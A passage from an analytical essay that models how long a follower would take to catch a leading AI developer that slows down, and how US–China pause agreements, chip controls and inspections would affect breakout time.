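| 3.5 | 8 months | 13 months | never |
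| 1.4 | 6.7 months | 9.7 months | 16 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12 months |

In the first column, the leader always gives up exactly six months of progress before the follower draws level, whether it slows a little for a long time or stops at once, so Amodei's limit holds for every kind of slowdown. In the middle column, a leader that halts gives up 8.3 months of progress before it loses its lead, while one that cuts its pace to a quarter gives up 9.9. A gentle slowdown therefore uses up less of the lead for each month of progress forgone, because the follower has to close more of the gap through its own research.

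A leader that slows down and is never caught can still lose most of its lead. If the leader halves its pace and the follower had been getting four-fifths of its progress from diffusion, the gap shrinks from 7 points towards 2.6, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months towards 6.8. If the follower had been getting half its progress from diffusion, the gap shrinks towards nothing. The leader stays in front, but if a dangerous model turned up, even a short halt could let the follower catch up.

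Gan's full model, in which better AI speeds up research, has a similar threshold. When the two developers' AI is equally capable, it makes their research equally productive, so the developer with more research capacity pulls ahead. For the follower Gan assumes, the leader could cut the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 50% to 0.86% and keep its lead. If it cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

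The 0.86% minimum assumes that the leader has 58 times the follower's research compute. With 16 times as much, the same rule gives a minimum of about 3%, which would still be a cut of nearly 94%. But a leader at the minimum has no margin. In Gan's scenario, a leader at almost exactly that share takes 47 months instead of 18 to surpass human scientists in every field, and the follower catches up just as the leader gets there.

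The timing of a slowdown matters as well as its size. Gan compares several slowdown rules by how short the catch-up time gets while the follower races at full speed.

| Rule for the leader | Shortest catch-up time along the way |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9 months |
| 5% of compute for capability research throughout, 25% for safety | 4.5 months |
| Research must use an older model | 3.9 months |
| A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe | 1.5 months |

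The risk ceiling and the older-model rule slow the leader most near the end, when its models are strongest and the follower has already gained ground. Gan's scenario assumes that a leader at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, the high end of his range. With the follower racing too, the overall chance is 80%. Steady limits on compute lower it to 41%, but the older-model rule raises it to 87% and the risk ceiling to 97%, because both developers then spend longer with highly capable and dangerous systems. These percentages depend on his assumptions, but the warning about rules that take effect late seems sound.

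One of Amodei's own proposals is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Like a two-month delay in selling models to customers, a fixed waiting period would set a company back little today but a great deal once AI does most of the research. Amodei may intend this, but the leader's remaining catch-up time also matters most at that point.

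According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. The blog points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the delay. If the report is accurate, the six-week delay is much shorter than the six to 12 months that a follower six months behind would need to catch up after the leader stopped completely.

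### What would lengthen the catch-up time

A leader can gain time by slowing the follower's own research, for instance through chip controls, or by reducing diffusion through better security and limits on distillation. Gan finds that, for small changes, each 1% cut in the follower's own research gains the leader 1% of the calendar lag, while each 1% cut in diffusion gains it 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag.

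With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both differences are six months, so a 10% cut in either own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is only 8.3 months, the cut in own research still adds about 0.6 months, but the cut in diffusion adds only a little over 0.2. Anti-distillation measures should therefore be valued about as highly as chip controls if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, but chip controls should come first if they depend on them less.

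Larger cuts add more in Gan's full model:

- Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.
- Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.
- Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. The follower starts with the same capacity, so the effect takes time to build.

None of these figures includes the cost of the policy or the chance that it fails.

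Gan applies the cuts to a follower that is still six months behind. If the leader reduces diffusion well before it slows down, the gap has time to widen first. In the constant-speed example with u at 3.9, halving diffusion on the day of a halt gives a catch-up time of about 16 months. Halving it a year earlier lets the gap grow from 7 points to almost 11 and raises the catch-up time to 21 months. On these numbers, the measures against distillation that American companies introduced in October 2026 will lengthen the catch-up time more for a slowdown that begins in late 2027 than for one that begins now, provided they keep working.

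### Limits on inputs

In December 2026 ChinaTalk asked what would happen to Chinese AI if America slowed down alone. In its baseline, Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. It argues that the second figure matters more when deciding whether to slow down. The present lag exists while America is moving at full speed and Chinese developers are benefiting from its work, and a slowdown would change that.

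The 13 to 14 months is an estimate of how far behind Chinese developers would be if they had never been able to follow American ones, so it isn't a catch-up time either. They have already learned a great deal from American models and would keep that knowledge. A halted leader would have that long before being caught only if diffusion stopped completely at the halt and the follower then had to build the missing research capability itself.

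ChinaTalk's first scenario limits what American companies may use, such as compute or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. This is partly because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so losing a large share of their compute would set the companies back less than one might expect.

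By the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of compute adds a little over three months of lead. If American developers gave up half their compute, a measured lead of 6.5 months would eventually fall to about three, assuming distillation still helped their Chinese rivals as much as before. If they gave up three-quarters, the lead would disappear. Distillation would probably help less as the gap narrowed, so the actual losses should be somewhat smaller.

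A cap on compute would be more dangerous than a one-off cut, which leaves the ratio of American to Chinese compute stable if both then grow at the same rate. If American compute stopped growing and Chinese compute kept growing fivefold a year, a 16-fold American advantage would vanish in 21 months. China may not be able to sustain that growth, since most of its AI compute depends on American chips, but a government that set a cap would still need to monitor Chinese compute and adjust the cap.

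The effect of restricting automated research is harder to estimate. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration. This suggests that a complete ban on automated research would reduce the pace by somewhat less than half. A follower that gets at least half its progress from the leader would not overtake a leader moving at that reduced pace. But if the follower kept using AI for its own research and began to accelerate, the leader's relative position would get much worse each year.

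### Delayed releases

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep improving their models internally at full speed but test each new one for longer before releasing it. This isn't a slowdown in Amodei's sense, but Chinese developers have to wait longer for models to learn from. In ChinaTalk's example, following America is worth about six months to Chinese developers, and the American companies delay release by six months. The Chinese developers then lose roughly six months of access to new models, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change. ChinaTalk suggests the true gap might even widen.

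Gan's equation can be adapted to show why. Suppose the follower learns only from released models, and the leader releases each one *h* months after finishing it. The released frontier is then a × h points below the real one, and diffusion depends on the smaller, public gap. The real gap settles at:

G = (a − b) / δ + a × h

Without the delay, only the first term remains. With the earlier figures, a six-month delay adds 7 points, so the gap between the follower and the leader's best internal model eventually grows from 7 points (six months) to 14 (12 months). The public gap returns to 7 points once releases resume.

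For the first six months, though, an index of released models would show Chinese developers catching up when they were falling behind. With no new American releases, the public gap would shrink from 7 points to about 2, while the real gap grew to about 9.

The doubling is an upper limit. Ideas can leave a company through hiring, espionage and gossip before it releases a model. If only half of diffusion comes from released models, delaying a release by six months adds three months to the real lag. The delay doesn't add to the lag at all if the follower takes nothing from the leader.

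According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. This may be weak evidence about China, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on one demanding cyber test within weeks of its announcement, so Anthropic probably lost much of that lead to another American company. A rule that delayed every American developer equally would avoid this problem. ChinaTalk expects the companies to lose revenue, but doesn't assume that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

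### If the follower changes course

All these calculations assume that the follower's research effort stays on a fixed path, but a Chinese company that has been distilling American models might respond to a halt by moving people and chips into its own research. In the constant-speed example, if the follower doubles the speed of its own research when the leader stops, it catches up in about eight months instead of 12. To catch up in six months, the length of the original lag, it would have to make its own research more than three times as fast.

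A follower could plausibly double its own research. Gan's follower does only as much original research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, while a 16-fold compute ratio implies that it has 6%. If copying explains the difference, a company that stopped copying could roughly double its research without buying more chips. ByteDance, which says it no longer distils other companies' models, is already trying something like this. Tripling looks much harder because, under Gan's assumptions, it would take nine times the compute, and better algorithms would have to make up for any shortage of chips.

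A slowdown could also change the supply of chips. Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months on both sides, whatever the leader does. But American companies that train less may order fewer chips, and chipmakers would look for other buyers. If export controls loosened at the same time and a follower's research compute quadrupled, its own research would double and the catch-up time would again fall to about eight months. If the controls held and the leader kept adding chips during the halt, it would restart with more compute than it had when it stopped.

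Other Chinese advantages probably matter less over a year or so. Qian examines several that people in Washington often raise. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into AI compute without more advanced chips and memory. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. An American slowdown would not quickly remove either constraint.

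The follower might slow down too, which would lengthen every figure here, but there is little sign of that so far. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that Beijing rejected Amodei's call and that the state newspaper China Daily described it as a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology research, thinks China does take AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the follower will race at full speed unless the two governments agree otherwise.

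### How large a lead would be enough

Qian raises a different objection. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that America should widen its lead through export controls and measures against distillation, so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's own advice is to keep the lead "as large as possible", which sets no threshold for starting the slowdown.

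She thinks the reason is partly psychological. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on general capability over the past year, but people still describe China as catching up or about to win. She warns that if people judge the American lead by fear rather than by measurement, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

Given the length of a planned halt, the formula gives the lead needed to avoid being overtaken. To stop for a year, a leader must be 12 months ahead of a follower that gets none of its pace from the leader, 8.7 months ahead of one that gets half its pace that way, and 6 months ahead of one that gets four-fifths. These figures double for a two-year halt. A leader that wants to still be ahead when it restarts needs a larger lead.

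The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal first decided that governments would need a year to respond to a breakout. Amodei's "extra year or two" could play the same role for AI, but neither he nor anyone Qian spoke to has said how large a lead a developer would need before it could begin to slow down.

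## Breakout time in an agreement to pause AI

If the United States and China agreed to stop building more capable models, the frontier would stop moving, so a breakout estimate would have a fixed target again. A government that fears losing its lead would want to know how soon a cheating follower could reach the leader's frozen level, while one that fears the technology itself would care more about how soon any developer could reach a dangerous level above what the agreement permits. These two times can differ widely, because a follower could be six months behind the leader while both are years from the dangerous level.

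### A ceiling set by time to danger

A proposal published online in September 2026, ahead of that month's summit between Trump and Xi, borrows its method from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. It counts an AI as dangerous if the AI can improve itself without human help, or if people could use it to carry out a biological attack. Negotiators would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous AI. Freezing developers at their current capabilities would not guarantee any particular amount of warning.

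Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or fewer chips per organisation. In one example, permitting GPT-6 might give the same breakout time as permitting the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many chips. Under Gan's rule that four times the compute doubles the pace of research, twice the chips would raise the pace by 41%. The breakout times would then be equal only if Fable 5.0 left 41% more research to do. Nobody knows how many extra chips would offset a weaker model, so negotiators would have to guess.

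The limits would also change during the pause. If someone published a much more efficient training method, the body in charge could order developers to delete the best permitted model. If someone released the weights of a model above the ceiling, the body could cut the number of chips each organisation may hold.

The author thinks AI is only one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, so a breakout time of two to three years would require undoing some progress. The proposal suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But nobody can recall open models, which the author puts six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Even if developers deleted every closed model above that level, the breakout time would only increase to roughly one and a half to two and two-thirds years, and limits on chips would have to provide the rest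 of the delay.

### Whether enrichment speeds up too

According to the proposal, AI differs from uranium because each advance in AI speeds up the next, while having half the uranium for a bomb does not help a state enrich the other half. This is true of the amount of uranium but not of its enrichment level. The plant in the earlier example needed more than eleven months to reach 20% enrichment and only five weeks to do the rest. Similarly, on Gan's path for a leader whose models speed up its research, the first fifth of the capability scale takes 9.7 months and the last fifth takes about three weeks.

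The two processes therefore speed up in a similar way, though for different reasons. The Iran deal already allowed for this by capping enrichment at 3.67%, far below weapons grade. The proposal's main idea, that a ceiling must sit well below the danger level, is sound for both technologies.

Engineers can calculate how much enrichment will speed up, but nobody can do the same for AI. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive over the scale. He also cites the AI Futures Project's forecasts for the same stretch of progress, with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. A ceiling that left two years of warning under one of these forecasts could leave much less, or much more, under another.

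Because of this uncertainty, the author asks for two to three years of breakout time, to be confident of getting at least one. The author would rather plan for three years and get one than plan for one and get four months. In both cases, the plan overestimates breakout time by a factor of three. That margin may be too small, since estimates of algorithmic progress alone gave waits of 8 to 30 months, a nearly fourfold range, for a follower whose chip supply stays the same.

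The one-year minimum has a weaker basis than the minimum for Iran, which was based on the time governments would need to respond. The paper calls the figure somewhat arbitrary and notes that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. Judging whether a year is enough would require a list of the steps needed to confirm and respond to a breach of an AI agreement.

### How the time shrinks during a pause

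A breakout time that is long enough when an agreement is signed may later become too short. In Gan's main example, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to reach a halted leader. If both countries pause and the follower starts cheating after a year, it needs only 8.6 months, or 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

The capability gap is the same on all three dates, but the follower's compute doubles every six months in the example, whether or not anyone uses it for research. After a year the follower has four times as many chips and can do its own research twice as fast. Its catch-up time falls by less than half, because the help it gets from the leader's existing advances does not grow with its chips.

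The same arithmetic applies to the dangerous level. The table below extends Gan's equations beyond the two years he reports and adds a secret project that, at the start, would have needed three years to reach that level. The project learns nothing from others, and compute keeps doubling every six months in both columns.

| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Time to reach the leader's frozen level | Time to reach danger, if three years at the start |
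|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 36 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 26 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 18 months |
| 36 | 3.5 months | 11 months |
| 60 | 1.1 months | 3.4 months |

A three-year margin would fall below the author's one-year minimum within three years. The proposal therefore depends on its limit on chips. If the limit held, growth in compute would no longer shorten the breakout time, although better algorithms still could.

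### The monitoring needed to deter cheating

The response window is the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance before it is too late. Gan calculates the leader's window as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own research. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later, because the follower would then catch up in 8.6 months.

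He then asks whether both countries would choose to comply. Each one either pauses or secretly advances. The table gives the value of each outcome to a country, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause, worth 2.5, to a race, worth 1.0. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses. Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers in time that the other is cheating will restart, since racing is worth more to it than waiting (1.0 against 0.6). The cheat's payoff then falls from 3.2 to 1.0.

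A would-be cheat therefore has to weigh the chance of discovery. If monitoring would reveal a secret programme *m* times a month on average, and the window lasts *w* months, then:

Chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−mw)

Cheating stops being worthwhile once this chance reaches 32%, because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average 2.5. That requires *m* × *w* to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months. With a 5.7-month window, it must be at least 0.067, about twice as high.

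Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times *m*, so neither country will accept an *m* above 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives the shortest workable window, 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but a joint pause would be worth only 0.7 after paying them, so both countries would rather race.

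Deterrence in this sense is weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Even the most monitoring that either country would pay for would catch only about half of secret advances begun on the first day. A government would pay for near-certain detection, which the Iran deal's supporters wanted, only if it valued the pause far more than the countries in this example do.

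### How far the date depends on the assumptions

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to strategic control. He also chose the monitoring cost, the growth of compute and the risks of catastrophe, and he assumed the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. The leader could also cheat, and Gan assumes that the follower would then have 12 months to respond. The 18.9 months are therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The next table shows how the date moves when one assumption changes.

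| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the game covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The leader has 14 times the follower's research compute, not 58 times | 8.0 |
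| The leader has 6 times the follower's research compute | 2.5 |
| The leader has twice the follower's research compute | never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

The compute ratio matters most when applying the result to America and China. With the Institute for Progress's 16-fold ratio, the last date for a pause to begin would be around month eight or nine. With the Federal Reserve's ratio of about five, it would be in the first two or three months, if a pause could begin at all. A follower with more chips catches up sooner, which shortens the response window.

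Chip controls would therefore make a pause easier to keep, whereas the usual argument for them is about winning the race. A larger capability gap between the two countries can make up for a smaller compute ratio. A follower with as much compute as the leader would have to be at least 11.6 months behind for the pause to start, assuming it learned nothing from the leader.

If an agreement pauses countries at the same level, a country that cheats takes the lead with any secret advance. Its time to reach the frozen level is zero, so negotiators would have to decide how large a lead would be useful to it.

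Governments that agree to pause because they fear a race may find it harder to threaten one. The game gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe and a joint pause 10%, while Gan's own simulation gives 80% for a race and 2.3% for a three-year pause. With the simulation's figures, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After six months, enough safety research has accumulated to make the threat believable, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

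### What a successful cheat would gain

Gan also notes that the follower might not gain much by overtaking the frozen leader. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full three years, the follower passes the leader's frozen level. But the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.

Once the follower takes the lead, it has no one to learn from and must rely on its own research, which is much slower. The leader restarts with 64 times as much compute as it had when it stopped, and makes progress in 3.6 months that would otherwise have taken 18.

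The game therefore assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a country could use it to damage its rival before either finishes. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's cheating would not count as a breakout. The September proposal doesn't need this assumption, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon does harm even if its developer later falls behind.

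But the leader's 3.6-month sprint is itself dangerous. If the pause collapsed, each country could immediately use chips it had accumulated over years for research. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up to a detailed proposal for a slowdown, reports that the researcher Tom Davidson calls such compute "dry tinder".

### Plan A and the choice of what to limit

That proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They raise the permitted level of capability together, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also force AI laboratories to be more transparent and would spread power across more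 companies and countries.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example. Plan A is meant to make the pause last by controlling chips. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, the two countries would jointly supervise the few companies that make AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of those chips to data centres that the other country can inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

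The 1.5% looks cautious by the project's own estimates. *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% interval of 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute for a Chinese effort that starts hiding chips a year before the deal, if America enforces the deal competently. The estimate of a decade is harder to judge. The table below uses Gan's equations to calculate how long a secret project with 1.5% of the leader's initial research compute and no outside help would take to surpass human scientists in every field.

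| Level at which the pause begins | Hidden compute stays the same | Hidden compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| AI that automates machine-learning engineering | 22 years | 4 years |
| Halfway from there to surpassing human scientists | 5 years | 2 years |

A breakout time of a decade is plausible if the pause begins early and the secret project gets no more chips, but it is far too optimistic if either condition fails. *Additional research for Plan A* seems to agree that the pause must begin early, because it warns that secret projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding.

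Plan A restricts new algorithms but lets the supply of chips grow, because its planners reason that ideas leak to secret projects and chips don't. This makes sense against a hidden laboratory, which would have few chips while the inspected data centres expand. It does nothing about the risk that a government openly abandons the deal and seizes all the inspected chips on its territory. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes an economy that still roughly doubles every year under the plan, so there would be a lot to seize. To address this, Plan A would put each side's newest computers where the other side can reach and destroy them, but it is doubtful that either government would accept that.

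Other designs limit compute instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a similar cap but points out that developers would still make progress by improving their data and algorithms. Because either more chips or better algorithms would shorten breakout time, an agreement has to limit both to keep it steady.

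Finke focuses mainly on how such an agreement should end. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, and the other countries would need time to stay ahead of an outsider building one.

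But a fixed notice period, like any fixed response time, can become too short as the catch-up time shrinks. In Gan's main example, the catch-up time falls below four months after about 33 months. A follower that resumed work on the day it gave notice would then catch up before the notice period ended. Politics could also end an agreement well before that point. *Introducing Plan A* notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended its participation.

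### What inspectors would have to count

In Iran, inspectors could verify nearly everything needed to estimate breakout time. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors regularly check these declarations by measuring the material, examining the layout of each plant and watching it with cameras. An AI agreement would need comparable checks for each quantity in the calculation.

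| In the Iranian estimate | In an AI agreement | Could inspectors check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working centrifuges | AI chips, and what they are doing | Largely, in declared data centres |
| Hidden centrifuge plants | Undeclared chips | Only as an estimated range |
| Uranium at each level of enrichment | Weights of the most capable models | Declared copies only |
| Work needed per kilogram | Research needed per step in capability | No |
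| 25 kg of U-235 | The capability that counts as dangerous | Only through an agreed test |

Chips are the most promising thing to monitor. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for checking compute because frontier AI requires it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave, if governments let them in. Inspectors could later do some of this work remotely, using chips that report their own location.

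Knowing where the chips are isn't enough, because a developer can switch them from serving customers to training a forbidden model. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can check for a similar switch by sampling the product. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that checking only the total compute used for training, or the split between training and serving customers, would probably not be enough. One reason is that reinforcement learning is mostly a model producing answers, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors would need evidence of what each large job was doing, without learning the developer's secrets. *Introducing Plan A* says the equipment for this is one to two years from being ready.

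Inspectors can ignore ordinary computers for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, the same model would need only about 1% after two years. Limiting algorithmic research would therefore also keep down the number of machines inspectors have to worry about.

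Model weights are much harder to verify than uranium. An inspector can watch a company delete a model but can't show that nobody kept a copy, and Kimi K3's weights would fit on a single large hard drive. A careful analyst would therefore have to assume that a cheater starts from the best model its country ever trained. Deleting models, as the September proposal suggests, might slow a cheater down, but inspectors could not vouch for any of the added time.

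Research speed is the largest unknown in estimating breakout time under a pause. Nobody knows how fast a secret team with 10,000 chips would improve last year's best model. Governments could find out by giving a team those resources and timing its progress, but the agreement forbids that research. They could instead estimate the speed from records made before the pause, but those estimates would become less reliable as new ideas accumulated.

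Governments would also have to interpret what the inspectors found. Missing chips might be an accounting error or the beginning of a secret project. Gan's game avoids this problem by assuming that every finding is true. In practice, a false alarm could start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, so governments would want time to rule out an innocent explanation. Each month they spent doing so would shorten the response window.
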